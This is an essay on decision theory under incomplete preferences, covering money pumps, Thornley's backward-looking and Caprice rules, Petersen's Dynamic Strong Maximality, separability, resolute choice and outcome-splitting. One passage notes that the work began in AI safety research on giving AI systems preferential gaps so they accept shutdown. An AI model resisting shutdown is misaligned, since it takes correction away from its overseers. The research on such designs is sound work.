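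In the single-souring pump, she tosses a coin at the first offer. If she keeps A, the pump ends. If she takes B, she has turned down A, so she refuses A− and keeps B. She ends up with A or B with equal probability, and never with A−. Status quo maintenance is just as safe here, but it would never have let her become an artist.

The protection extends to any number of successive swaps. Suppose that what she holds now isn't strictly worse than anything she has turned down, which is trivially true at the start. There are two cases when the next offer comes.

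- If she strictly prefers the new option, she takes it. It can't be worse than something she turned down earlier, because by transitivity her current holding would then have been worse than that thing too.
- If she doesn't prefer the new option, she can keep what she has. She swaps only if the new option passes the rule.

Either way, what she holds afterwards still isn't strictly worse than anything she has turned down. So the rule never conflicts with her preferences in a series of swaps, and twenty rounds of single-souring would no longer leave her worse off. This assumes that she can always keep what she has. If she had turned down good versions of two jobs and later had to choose between bad versions of both, either choice would break the rule.

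Elliott Thornley, who proposed the policy in *There are no coherence theorems*, words it as a ban on *settling* on the worse option. An agent that had turned down A could therefore still accept A− temporarily if it knew it could trade A− for something better than A.

Memory doesn't help the agent in single-sweetening. At the first offer she hasn't turned anything down, so she tosses a coin and keeps A half the time. If she takes B, the second offer is a choice between B and A+. Neither is worse than A, so she tosses again and ends up with each a quarter of the time. The coin-tosser has the same odds. A rule that uses only the past can't prevent the mistake, if it is one, because it happens at the first offer, when she has no history.

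### Looking ahead as well

Thornley proposed a second rule to address this problem in his reply to *why not subagents*. He called it the Caprice Rule, after Brian Weatherson's rule of the same name for people who can't settle on a single set of probabilities.

The rule treats an agent with gaps as having several utility functions, much like the members of Wentworth's committee. She prefers one option to another if every function ranks it at least as high and at least one ranks it higher. These scores would do for the jobs:

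| | A− | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored mainly by pay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Scored mainly by art | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Both rows put A+ above A and A above A−. B comes last by pay and first by art, so she has a gap between B and each of the bank jobs.

The Caprice Rule forbids a series of trades if another available series ends in something that all of the agent's utility functions rank at least as high and at least one ranks higher. The agent then chooses arbitrarily among the remaining series.

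In single-souring, the three series end in A, B and A−. A scores higher than A− in both rows, so she drops the series ending in A− and is left with A or B. In single-sweetening, the three series end in A, B and A+, and she drops the one ending in A. Both remaining series begin with swapping A for B, so she always makes that swap and then chooses between B and A+. If she chooses evenly, she gets each half the time.

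Thornley points out that the rule implies both the backward-looking policy and a forward-looking one: the agent won't settle on an option if she will be able to settle on a strictly better one later. The forward-looking policy is what protects her in the single-sweetening money pump.

The Caprice Rule also defeats Gustafsson's pump against cautious people, in which the woman holds A and is offered A−, A−−, B and B− in turn. Under the rule, A ranks above A− and A−−, and B ranks above B−. She therefore refuses both pay cuts, and at the third offer she can take B or keep A. Keeping A is safe because she won't accept B− after turning down B. However, refusing B− because she earlier turned down B violates decision-tree separability.

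Foresight alone does not always protect an agent with gaps in her preferences. Suppose she is naive and has no memory. At each offer she looks at every outcome still within reach, rules out any that another one beats, and heads for one of the rest. This works in single-sweetening, because she can see from the start that A+ beats A. In single-souring, she rules out A− at the first offer and chooses evenly between A and B. But if she takes B, only B and A− are within reach at the second offer. B doesn't beat A−, so she again chooses evenly, and overall she ends up with A− a quarter of the time. The backward-looking agent has the opposite weakness: she can fail in single-sweetening but not in single-souring.

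### Petersen's rule

Petersen wanted a rule that combines memory and foresight and comes with a proof. The work began in AI safety, where Thornley had proposed giving AI systems preferential gaps to make them willing to shut down when somebody presses a button. Wentworth and David Lorell had argued that gaps lead agents to follow plans worse than others available to them, and Petersen set out to refute this.

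The rule builds on a rule for single choices that Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, calls Strong Maximality. Under Strong Maximality, an agent may choose an option from a set if nothing in the set is strictly preferred to it, or to anything linked to it by a chain of exact ties. To apply this, she crosses out every option that another one beats, then crosses out anything exactly tied with a crossed-out option, repeating the second step until there is nothing more to remove.

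Bradley's example is a teacher who knows her students' marks only to within a range:

| | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher counts one student as better at a subject only if that student's whole range lies above the other's. Ann ranks above Bob because she is clearly better at maths and their English ranges overlap. Bob and Carol rank equal because each is clearly better at one subject. Ann and Carol overlap in both, so the teacher doesn't rank them. If she has one prize to give and crosses out only students whom someone else beats, Ann and Carol remain. Strong Maximality also removes Carol, because she is tied with Bob, whom Ann beats. This makes a difference only because the teacher's ranking isn't transitive. The woman with the two jobs has transitive preferences, so for her Strong Maximality keeps exactly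 the options that nothing else beats.

Dynamic Strong Maximality applies this to plans, meaning complete accounts of what the agent will do at every offer. At any point in a decision tree, she may follow a plan if it meets two conditions:

1. Strong Maximality permits it among the plans still available.
2. No other plan strictly dominated it at an earlier point.

The second condition only breaks ties among plans that meet the first, so it never requires her to choose against a preference.

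At the first offer in single-souring, plans ending in A and plans ending in B both qualify. If she takes B, then at the second offer keeping B and taking A− both meet the first condition. Taking A− fails the second condition, because the plan to keep A was better and was available at the first offer, so she keeps B. In single-sweetening, the plan to keep A fails the first condition at the first offer, so she swaps and then chooses between B and A+. The odds are the same as under the Caprice Rule.

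Petersen proves that a naive chooser who uses this rule is dynamically consistent when no chance events are involved. Any plan she finds acceptable now will still be acceptable later, and any continuation she finds acceptable later would have been acceptable to her earlier. She can therefore keep reconsidering without harm, and she can reach exactly the outcomes that Strong Maximality would permit if all were offered together. This is an advantage over status quo maintenance, which prevents exploitation in single-souring by ruling out B, a perfectly good outcome.

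The result also holds under uncertainty, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what she plans to do after it. This condition holds for ordinary luck, but it fails if an employer bases his offers on a guess about whether she would later accept a pay cut.

Sophisticated choosers pose a different difficulty, because a gap at the last choice leaves them with no single prediction to reason back from. Petersen uses a method that Rabinowicz suggested in 1995, in which the agent solves the tree once for each way the last choice might go and then picks the best of the solutions. In effect, she considers every plan that never has her act against a preference, and sticks to the one she picks unless she finds a positive reason to deviate.

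Even with splitting, ordinary Strong Maximality can go wrong under backward induction, as a small change to Bradley's classroom example shows. If Bob's maths range is raised to 70–79, Ann still ranks above him because she is clearly better at maths. Bob now ranks above Carol because their maths ranges overlap and he is clearly better at English. Ann and Carol remain unranked.

The teacher must first decide whether to give the prize to Carol or hold it over for a final round between Ann and Bob. In a final round she would pick Ann, so her first decision is between Carol and Ann. She doesn't rank those two and may pick Carol. But if she had compared all three at once, she would have ruled Carol out, because Bob beats Carol. By using backward induction, she eliminated Bob at the final round, before she could compare him with Carol.

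Petersen traces the failure to violations of property β. Ann and Carol are both permissible when they are the only options, but only Ann is permissible once Bob is added. Backward induction compares options only within a small part of the tree, and an agent that violates β can't rely on those comparisons. Dynamic Strong Maximality also takes the rest of the tree into account. Petersen proves that a sophisticated chooser who follows it always reaches an outcome that Strong Maximality would permit among all those in the tree. In the classroom example, that outcome is Ann. A further theorem covers uncertainty, this time including cases like the employer who guesses.

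Giving the prize to Carol is a less serious failure than the drift from B to A− in single-souring. The teacher passes over Bob, whom she ranks above Carol, but she would never have given him the prize in the final round anyway. If her preferences were transitive, she would rank Ann above Carol and the problem would disappear. The drift from B to A−, by contrast, can happen to someone whose preferences are transitive and who regrets the result for an obvious reason.

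Petersen's later talk at Oxford, *Dynamic Consistency with Preferential Gaps*, presented three results. The first is that ordinary maximal choice fails under backward induction. The second is a rule that guarantees consistency without requiring transitivity, and the third is a limit on how far following that rule can make an agent look as though it had complete preferences. Petersen's *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom* is forthcoming in the journal *Theory and Decision*. According to its abstract on the philosophy directory PhilPeople, it characterises the most permissive rule of this kind for agents whose preferences are incomplete but transitive. Permissiveness matters because an agent could avoid both pumps by always ranking every bank job above every artist's job, but it would then no longer have a gap.

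A resolute chooser makes a plan at the start and carries it out whatever happens. She needs none of these methods to avoid exploitation, because she never abandons a good plan for a worse one.

The table gives the probability of each final job, assuming the agent knows which offers are coming and, when its rule permits more than one option, picks each with equal probability.

| Rule | Souring: A | Souring: B | Souring: A− | Sweetening: A | Sweetening: B | Sweetening: A+ |
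|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss, no memory | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Status quo maintenance | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Backward-looking rule | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Foresight, no memory | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Caprice Rule | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Dynamic Strong Maximality | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The losses are in the columns for A− under souring and A under sweetening. Only the last two rules have a zero in both.

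### Offers she can't foresee

Those two zeros depend on the agent knowing which offers are coming, which was Wentworth's objection to the Caprice Rule. An agent can care about the future and plan for it without knowing which trades it will be offered. Wentworth's example is the pizza order in *why not subagents*, where mushroom, anchovy and pepperoni stand for A, B and A+. When someone offers to swap the mushroom pizza for anchovy, the diners don't know whether anybody will offer pepperoni later. He suspects that rules like this one rely on small, fully known decision trees, which are a poor model of the world.

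Thornley replied that an agent can treat the first swap as a lottery. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that an offer of A+ will follow if she takes B, and she would accept that offer with probability p. Her first choice is then between A and a lottery that gives her A+ with probability p/2 and B otherwise. If she prefers one of them, she takes it. If she has no preference, neither choice is a mistake. The same method works for larger trees, because she can predict her response to each later offer and use those predictions to describe her earlier options.

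Let q be the chance that A+ will follow, and suppose she plans to accept it if it does. On the scores in the table of utilities, keeping A is worth 2 by either pay or art. Taking B is worth 3q on average by pay, since B itself scores 0, and 3q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − q by art. So taking B is always better by art, and it is at least as good by pay when q is at least 2/3. She therefore has to swap if she thinks A+ is at least two-thirds likely to follow, and otherwise she may keep A.

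The reply succeeds only if she treats p as something she decides. If she treats her later coin toss as a fact about herself that she can only predict, then p is 1/2, and taking B gives her only an even chance of A+ even when the offer of A+ is certain. By pay, taking B is then worth 1.5, which is less than 2, so she may keep A and the pump works again. To avoid this, she has to compare A with every plan she could adopt, including the plan of accepting A+ for certain. Thornley speaks of the agent *deciding* on p, which suggests he has this comparison in mind.

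Even then, it answers a narrower charge than Wentworth's. At even odds she may keep A, and if she tosses a coin she will keep it half the time. If she keeps A when A+ really was coming, she does no better than someone who follows the backward-looking rule. She misses the raise, though she hasn't made a mistake, because no plan available to her was sure to turn out better.

Petersen goes further and considers an agent who hasn't thought of the possibility of A+. This agent thinks that taking B leads only to B, so she may keep A and learn too late that she missed A+. Petersen attributes the problem to the missing information, since an agent with complete preferences would have it too. If she were exactly indifferent between A and B, she would also choose arbitrarily at the first offer and regret it half the time.

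Settling on a preference in advance may not protect an agent from exploitation. Thornley considers an agent that can't look ahead and might face either of two pumps. In one, A+ becomes available only to those who take B. In the other, B+, an improved version of the artist's job, becomes available only to those who take A. If the pumps are equally likely and the agent takes A with probability p, its chance of losing is p/2 + (1 − p)/2, which is 1/2 whatever p is, so a fixed preference for A or for B doesn't help. If the A+ pump has a probability of 0.6 and the B+ pump 0.4, always taking B lowers the chance of a loss to 0.4. To lower it further, the agent has to find out more about which pump it will face.

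Learning about more future offers also adds computation. A series of thirty offers, each of which the agent can accept or refuse, has about a billion possible sequences of answers, and the Caprice Rule as stated compares them all. The backward-looking rule needs only a list of what the agent has turned down, and the agent can shorten that list by deleting anything worse than another item on it. An agent with limited time might reasonably remember everything and plan only a few offers ahead. It would still never end up with A− after turning down A, though it would sometimes miss a raise that came after the offers it had considered.

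## Is it rational to let past choices settle present ones?

Two women have the same preferences about the bank job (A, or A− at lower pay) and the artist's job (B). One of them turned down A this morning, and the other was never offered it. Each must now choose between A− and B, and neither prefers one to the other. Under the backward-looking rule, the first woman must take B, because A− is strictly worse than a job she has refused, but the second may take either.

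Decision-tree separability rules out this difference. As *Money-Pump Arguments* defines it, whether it is rational to take an option at a choice node doesn't depend on any part of the decision tree that the agent can't reach from that node. Let R(S | h) be the options in S that an agent may rationally take after the history h. When no further choices follow, separability requires R(S | h) to be the same for every h. The second woman may take either job, so the first must be free to take either as well:

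R({A−, B} | A refused) = R({A−, B} | no earlier offer) = {A−, B}

The backward-looking rule would leave the first woman only B, so it can't be a requirement of rationality if separability is true.

She can still follow the rule as a habit. Separability concerns what she may do, and she may take B. If she takes B every time, she never makes a choice that the principle rules out, and nobody moves her from A to A−. But the habit is no reply to Gustafsson's four-offer pump, in which she holds A and should supposedly accept a pay cut out of caution. To escape that argument, she has to say that her past makes it irrational to take B− at the last offer, which means rejecting separability.

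### The case for looking only forward

The economist Peter Hammond gave a well-known argument for separability in a 1988 paper, which Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, calls the seminal paper on dynamic choice. Hammond starts from the idea that only consequences should matter to a choice and makes two assumptions.

1. If two decision trees offer the same possible outcomes, then rational choice can lead to the same outcomes in both.
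2. An agent chooses at a node in the middle of a tree as it would if the tree began there.

He derives from these that the agent must choose as though it had a complete and transitive ranking. If its choices also respond smoothly to small changes in probability, it must maximize expected utility.

The example of the two jobs shows why the woman can satisfy both assumptions only by closing the gap. If she chooses once from {A, A−, B}, she may end up with A or B but not A−. In the single-souring pump, she faces the same three options in two steps, where she can either keep A or go on to choose between A− and B. Under the first assumption, she must again be able to end up with A or B but not A−. Under the second, she treats {A−, B} as a fresh choice, in which she may take A−. She could avoid A− by always keeping A, but then she could never end up with B, which would violate the first assumption.

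Someone with gaps can accept this reasoning and give up the second assumption, which is very close to separability. In this example, the woman with a memory satisfies the first assumption, which compares whole trees by their outcomes. She may end up with A or B whether she chooses in one step or two. For the woman without a memory, splitting the choice into two steps changes the possible outcomes. So the idea that only consequences matter doesn't by itself favor looking forward, because it doesn't settle whether we should consider the consequences of the whole tree or only those the agent can still reach.

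Gustafsson also uses a comparison with sunk costs to argue that only what the agent can still reach should count. Suppose someone pays $80 for a concert ticket, falls ill, and would now rather stay at home. Going anyway so as not to waste the ticket would be a mistake, because the $80 is gone whatever she does. Gustafsson thinks the dean's candidate would make the same mistake if he refused the last trade in the simple pump on the ground that he could once have kept his full professorship for free. It is irrational to pay for something you could keep for free, but by the last trade he no longer has that option, so paying may not be irrational.

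The comparison works well against the candidate, who prefers to pay, but much less well against the woman who has turned down A. The concertgoer's mistake is to go out because of money she can't recover when she would prefer an evening at home. If she had no preference between going and staying, she could go because she had a ticket and lose nothing. The woman with the two jobs is in that position. Her refusal of A may be a poor reason to take B, but if she tossed a coin instead, she would have no reason for her choice.

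### Keeping to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen rejected separability in a 1990 book that defends resolute choice, which means carrying out a plan even at points where one would have chosen differently without the plan. He describes this as a "cooperative arrangement" between a person's present self and her future selves.

Jaffray shows what such a person can gain, using an urn made famous by Daniel Ellsberg. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, because they know the odds of red. Say a woman values a ticket that pays $100 on red at $33.33, its average payout, but values the same ticket on black alone, or on yellow alone, at only $25. She has two options:

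- She can take a fixed ticket. It pays $1 for certain, plus $100 if a coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow.
- She can wait for the coin. After heads, she chooses between the $100 ticket on red and a $100 ticket on black with $2 added. After tails, she chooses between the red ticket and a $100 ticket on yellow with $2 added.

The coin removes the uncertainty about the mixture. Black and yellow together have a probability of 2/3, and the coin picks each half the time, so the chance that coin and ball match is 1/3 whatever the urn contains. Before the toss, her plans are therefore worth these amounts to her:

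| Plan | Value before the toss |
|---|---|
| Wait, then choose red after either result | $33.33 |
| Take the fixed ticket | $34.33 |
| Wait, then choose black after heads and yellow after tails | $35.33 |

The last plan is the best, but she will want to abandon it. Once the coin has landed heads, the black ticket is a plain bet worth $27 to her, including the added $2, so she prefers the red ticket, which is worth $33.33. If she looks only forward, she foresees that she will switch to red, and so she takes the fixed ticket. That ticket pays exactly a dollar less than the matching plan, however the coin and the ball turn out. A resolute chooser gets the extra dollar by taking the black ticket after heads, even though she then prefers the red one.

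Her choice after heads also depends on what would have happened after tails. Suppose the choice after tails had been between red and black again, with no yellow ticket and nothing worth taking before the toss. The coin would then no longer protect her from the unknown mixture, and her best plan would be to choose red throughout. So after heads she takes black in one tree and red in the other, even though both offer her the same two tickets, which violates separability.

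Jaffray worries about whether anyone can stick to a past choice when each later self would rather switch. Game theory predicts that players who can't bind one another will each do what suits them at the time. He answers that a person's successive selves share many interests and can't hide their intentions from each other. He also describes a smaller commitment called justifiable choice. The agent takes only steps that belong to at least one undominated plan, meaning a plan for which no other plan does at least as well whatever happens. Among those steps, it chooses as it likes.

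In single-souring, this commitment would stop the woman from swapping B for A− and leave her free to do anything else. It protects people from paying to return to an earlier position. But Jaffray also constructs a decision tree in which an agent can follow a dominated plan even though each step belongs to some undominated plan.

### Risks already borne

The economist Mark Machina argued against separability in 1989, in defense of people who don't maximize expected utility. Gustafsson describes one such person, who prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. But she prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because either gamble might leave her with nothing and $3 million is the better prize.

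We can combine the two preferences in one decision tree. The agent first faces a draw that leaves her with nothing a third of the time. Otherwise, she chooses between $1 million for certain and an even chance of $3 million. Before the draw, planning to gamble gives her a 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 chance of $3 million, and planning to play safe gives her a 2/3 chance of $1 million. She prefers the first, so she plans to gamble. But if she gets past the draw and then considers only what lies ahead, she takes the certain $1 million.

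This reversal makes her exploitable. Before the draw, someone offers to remove the option of taking a certain $1 million, for a fee of $100. She pays because she predicts that she would otherwise take the certain million, and she prefers the gamble minus $100 to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. She could have had the same gamble for free by refusing the offer and then the certain million.

Machina replies that she reverses her plan only if she ignores the risk she has already run. Under expected utility theory, people can ignore it, because adding the same one-third chance of getting nothing to both options never changes which is better. But it does change which option she prefers. Machina compares a risk already borne to something already consumed. What a person wants for dinner depends on what she had for lunch, even though lunch is over. He argues that a person who has borne a one-third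 risk of getting nothing should likewise keep taking that risk into account when she chooses. She then gambles as she planned and has no reason to pay the $100.

His best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would rather toss a coin than simply give the treat to either child. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin points out that his mother prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. If she considered only the future, she would have to agree, both now and after every later toss. She sensibly tells him that he has had his chance.

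The example is persuasive because the mother cares about fairness, and the toss that Benjamin lost makes it fair to give Abigail the treat. (One could also include the fair toss in the description of what Abigail gets.) A similar reason is harder to find in the money case. The gambler preferred the certain million because she didn't want to risk getting nothing when she could avoid it. After the draw she *can* avoid that risk, and it isn't obvious why having escaped one danger should make her more willing to face another.

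### Rewards for having a policy

The essay *On Money-Pump Arguments*, a response to Gustafsson's book, rejects separability for a broader reason, which is that some decision problems reward agents for being updateless. Being updateless roughly means acting on the policy that it would have been best to adopt before finding out which situation one is in.

Philosophers often illustrate this kind of problem with an example from Derek Parfit, though the essay doesn't work through one itself. A man is stranded in the desert. A driver who is very good at reading people will take him to town only if she expects him to pay her $100 when they arrive. Once he is in town, he gains nothing by paying and would rather keep the money. If he considers only what he can still gain, he won't pay, and the driver can tell, so she leaves him in the desert. He would get the ride if he kept to a policy of paying.

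A defender of separability can answer that it is useful to be someone who pays, but paying is still irrational once the hitchhiker has arrived. Many irrational dispositions are useful when other people can detect them. This answer is consistent, though it implies that a perfectly rational man dies in the desert. Which side people take seems to depend on whether they think rationality is a property of acts or of policies, and the example doesn't settle that.

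The woman who remembers refusing A doesn't face this conflict between a good policy and a good act, because her policy never requires a sacrifice like the $100. Someone who judges acts and someone who judges policies can both approve of her taking B.

### Acting against a preference and breaking a tie

Gustafsson counts six ways of being resolute and rejects them all.

| What the agent does after adopting a plan | Gustafsson's objection |
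|---|---|
| Follows it even when she prefers not to | Choosing against one's own overall preference is irrational |
| Changes her preferences to fit it | If she has to change them to escape a pump, the old ones were irrational |
| Loses the ability to depart from it | People can still depart from their plans, and an option to bind herself would make a different tree |
| Forms a second-order preference for being steadfast | Anything she cares about already belongs among her ordinary preferences |
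| Cares whether she reached an outcome by sticking to the plan | Having made a plan is no reason, by itself, to stick to it |
| Follows it unless she prefers to depart from it | Departing isn't irrational if she doesn't prefer to stay |

To refuse the assistant professorship at the third offer of the upfront pump, the dean's candidate needs one of the first five. He might reason that following his plan leaves him better off than if he had never made it, because without it he would have paid $20. Gustafsson accepts that this is a good reason to make the plan. But by the third offer, the candidate's alternative is to take a job he prefers, not to pay $20.

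Even so, some philosophers think rationality can require choosing against a present preference. Their main example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is Warren Quinn's self-torturer. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can go up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. He can't feel the difference between neighboring settings, so he always prefers to go up. Yet he would rather be at 0 with no money than at 1,000 with $10 million and excruciating pain. If he follows his preference every week, he ends up in agony. Chrisoula Andreou argues in her book *Choosing Well* that he should stop at some point even though he prefers the next setting, because otherwise he will turn a good outcome into a terrible one.

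Thoma (2024), in *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them*, argues that we can reach this conclusion from the man's preferences alone. She uses the rule that excludes an outcome if another outcome beats both it and everything it beats. Applied to the whole series of choices, the rule excludes the agonizing settings, because some setting with a little pain and a good deal of money beats them and everything they beat. It also excludes paying the dean for a contract the candidate could have kept. The rule will sometimes require an agent to choose against a preference, but anyone who picks from a cycle has to do that, even when choosing only once. The proposal does require giving up time-slice rationality, the view that every requirement of rationality applies at a single moment.

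Using memory only to break ties can be defended without any of this. The woman who refuses A− after turning down A doesn't act against a preference, and she doesn't have to change her preferences or lose the ability to take A−, so Gustafsson's first three objections don't apply to her. The next two don't apply either, as long as she uses her past to choose between the jobs without caring about it for its own sake. Machina's gambler doesn't act against her preferences either, but that is because her present preferences already take account of the risk she has run.

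The sixth approach is the one that resembles the backward-looking rule, and Gustafsson treats it separately because his objection to the first approach doesn't apply to it. His example is the last choice in the four-offer pump. The woman planned to keep A and has just refused B, and she can now keep A or take B−. Her reason for not planning to take B− from the start was presumably that B was available and better. B is no longer available, so Gustafsson infers that she no longer has that reason to avoid B−. If she takes B−, her refusal of B will look irrational, but he holds that this is a fault in the earlier choice and doesn't affect the present one.

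*On Money-Pump Arguments* argues that Gustafsson's case against resolute choice itself relies on separability. This criticism is fair for the objection that a refused option can no longer count against B−, since that claim just restates the principle in dispute. It doesn't hold for all six objections, because one can think it irrational to choose against a preference without holding any view about decision trees.

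The defender of memory must also explain what is wrong with taking B−, since it is hard to point to any fault in it at the moment of choice. The best reply is probably that the fault lies in the two choices together. Gustafsson agrees that refusing B and then taking B− is irrational, but under his Principle of Rational Decomposition one of the two choices must be at fault. Someone who thinks, as Andreou does, that rationality applies to series of choices can say that each choice was permissible but the combination wasn't. The woman then has a reason to remember what she refused, because remembering helps her avoid the combination.

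Handfield (2013), in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, recommends status quo maintenance as a reasonable heuristic for choosing among goods that have no common measure. One could defend the backward-looking rule more modestly in the same way, as a sensible habit that rationality permits but does not require, which is consistent with separability. Gustafsson could still criticize the woman for refusing B at the third offer when it would have been rational for her to take B− at the fourth. But she keeps her salary, so the only remaining dispute is whether she deserves that criticism.

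### Should the order of the questions matter?

Xiong and Seligman (2011), in *A Logic of Questions for Rational Choice*, treat questions as a way of bringing new possibilities into consideration. They propose that the order of the questions should make no difference in the end. If it does, a clever questioner can lead a person into an unfortunate choice. From this condition they derive that rational preferences are transitive, without relying on a money pump.

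The companion paper by Seligman and Xiong (2011), *How Questions Guide Choices*, describes a choice as an exchange. You have an apple, somebody asks whether you would like an orange instead, and you exchange only if the orange is at least as good. Cyclic preferences cause trouble even when no money changes hands, as with the dean's candidate, who starts with the full professorship and prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full.

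- If the dean asks about the associate professorship first, the candidate keeps what he has. He then accepts the assistant professorship and ends up there.
- If the dean asks about the assistant professorship first, the candidate accepts it. He then exchanges it for the associate professorship and ends up there.

If he could rank the three contracts from best to worst, he would end up with the best one in either order. So among people who strictly prefer one of any two options, only those with transitive preferences are safe from the questioner.

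Xiong and Seligman use the same idea to explain Condorcet's voting paradox, in which a committee's majority preferences form a cycle although no member's preferences do. Suppose one member ranks three proposals x, y, z from best to worst, another ranks them y, z, x, and a third ranks them z, x, y. Two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x. If the chair holds a vote between two proposals and then between the winner and the third, the proposal she saves for last always wins.

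Order-independence is plausible only if it is limited to cases where the questions give the chooser no new information. In the satisfiability example from MacIver (2014), the chooser learns from an earlier question that a bet will pay, and she is right to change her answer. Separability allows for this, since it compares agents with the same beliefs.

Whether the argument also needs complete preferences depends on what a person does when she faces a gap. The table compares three policies for a woman who doesn't know what the next question will be. Having no job is worse for her than any other option. Under every policy she accepts an offer she strictly prefers and refuses one that is strictly worse, so the policies differ only in how she responds to gaps.

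| Where she starts and what she is asked | Exchanges only for something at least as good | May exchange across a gap, no memory | May exchange across a gap, backward-looking rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No job; A, then B | A | A or B | A or B |
| No job; B, then A | B | A or B | A or B |
| A; B, then A− | A | A, B or A− | A or B |
| A; A−, then B | A | A or B | A or B |

The first policy is Seligman and Xiong's exchange rule. It makes the order matter in the top two rows, because she takes whichever job comes first and then has no reason to leave it. Her preferences are transitive, so order-independence excludes gaps as well as cycles under this rule. Exact ties don't cause this problem, because if A and B were exactly equal, she could exchange either for the other and might end up with either one, whichever came first.

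The second policy fixes the top two rows but fails in the bottom two. There, the agent can end up with A− only if the question about B comes first, as in the single-souring money pump, although no one is exploiting the agent here.

Only the backward-looking rule gives the same possible results in both orders in every case, and this holds for any number of questions as long as her preferences are transitive. Under this rule, she can't end up with something strictly worse than anything she has turned down. By the end she has turned down every other option, so she holds one that no other option beats. She can also reach any such option. When she is offered it, she may accept, because it isn't worse than what she holds or anything she has refused, and she never has to give it up later. The possible results are therefore all the unbeaten options, whatever the order of the questions.

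This turns Xiong and Seligman's condition into an argument for using memory. A person with gaps who is willing to exchange across them can't always satisfy both separability and order-independence, even though both sound like ways of saying that history shouldn't matter. If she ignores what she has refused, the order of the questions affects where she may end up. Remembering her refusals removes that effect but limits what she may do next.

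The order of the offers can still affect how likely each result is. Suppose she has preferential gaps between three jobs and holds one. She is offered the other two in turn, and each time she tosses a coin to decide whether to switch. She has a one-in-two chance of ending up with the job offered last and a one-in-four chance of each of the others. A recruiter who wants to fill a particular post therefore does best to offer it last. This is manipulation of a sort, but the recruiter can't use it to move her to a job she ranks below one she could have had.

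## Can a history-dependent agent be described by fixed preferences?

A woman who follows the backward-looking rule has turned down a bank job (A). If she is then offered a choice between the artist's job (B) and the same bank job at lower pay (A−), she will take B. If nobody had offered her A, she might have taken A−. No single ranking of the jobs fits both cases, because ranking B above A− would rule out A− in the second case, and leaving the two unranked against each other would allow A− in the first.

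An observer can describe the agent with fixed preferences by treating "A− after refusing A" as a different outcome from plain A−, so that the agent ranks outcomes together with their histories. Or the observer can say that the agent's preferences began with gaps, which she fills as she makes choices. This would eventually leave her with a complete ranking.

### Putting the history into the outcome

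John Wentworth works through an example of splitting outcomes in *Why Subagents?*, an essay he posted on the forum LessWrong in 2019. A traveler prefers New York to Boston if she has just come from Washington, and Boston to New York if she has just come from Philadelphia. Wentworth splits New York into two states, according to where she came from. One list then fits all her choices:

1. New York, coming from Washington
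2. Boston
3. New York, coming from Philadelphia

If she comes from Washington, she can have the first or the second, and she takes the first. If she comes from Philadelphia, she can have the second or the third, and she takes the second.

The list also ranks one New York above the other, although she can never choose between them and Wentworth says she prefers neither. To respect that, we have to split Boston too, which gives two short, unconnected rankings.

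His general recipe is to split a state whenever the agent's later choices depend on how it got there, and to repeat this until they don't. We write C(S | h) for the options in the set S that an agent has not ruled out after the history h, and we replace each option x with the pair (x, h). This always works because an agent has only one history at a time, so choices made after one history can't contradict choices made after another.

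We can describe the woman with the two jobs using fewer states than there are possible histories. If she can accept or refuse each of ten offers, there are 1,024 possible sequences of answers. But if the only jobs are A−, A, A+ (the bank job at higher pay) and B, the state only has to record the best bank job she has refused.

| Bank jobs she has turned down | From {A−, B} she takes | From {A, B} she takes | From {A+, B} she takes |
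|---|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor A+ | Either | Either | Either |
| A but not A+ | B | Either | Either |
| A+ | B | B | Either |

Each row describes fixed preferences but doesn't completely rank the options. In the first two rows, she might choose either way between B and A, and between B and A+, although she prefers A+ to A. The last row would fit an exact tie between A+ and B, but only because the table includes no better jobs. If the artist's job improved slightly, she would still be undecided between it and A+. So adding the history makes her preferences fixed but doesn't give her a utility function, which would assign every option a number such that she always chose the option with the highest.

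### Which differences count?

Splitting outcomes by their history is too permissive, because any behavior fits some preferences over whole histories. We can give an option the number 1 if the agent takes it after a particular history and 0 if it doesn't. The agent then always takes an option with the highest number available. This works even for the dean's candidate, who pays $60 in three trades to get back the full professorship he started with. If "full professor after three trades" is a new outcome, he hasn't returned to the outcome he started with, and no money pump could show that anyone's preferences are inconsistent. We also can't use these numbers to predict what he will choose tomorrow, because he will be choosing after a history he has never had before.

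Wentworth's recipe splits states less readily, because it splits one only when the agent's later choices depend on how it reached that state. The dean's candidate would accept the same trades however he got his contract, so the recipe does not split any of the three contracts, and his preferences still form a cycle. But if he stops after one trip around the cycle, he trades away the full professorship at the start and keeps it at the end, so the recipe splits it into two states. The description then has no cycle, although he has still paid $60 for the contract he already had.

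The philosopher John Broome proposed a stricter test in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*. We should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The candidate has the same post at the same salary before and after the trades, and it is hard to see why having briefly held two other contracts should make the post better. By Broome's test, the full professorship before the trades and the one after them are the same outcome, so the candidate has cyclic preferences. If he had enjoyed moving between the ranks, the difference would count, and he would have paid the $60 for that experience.

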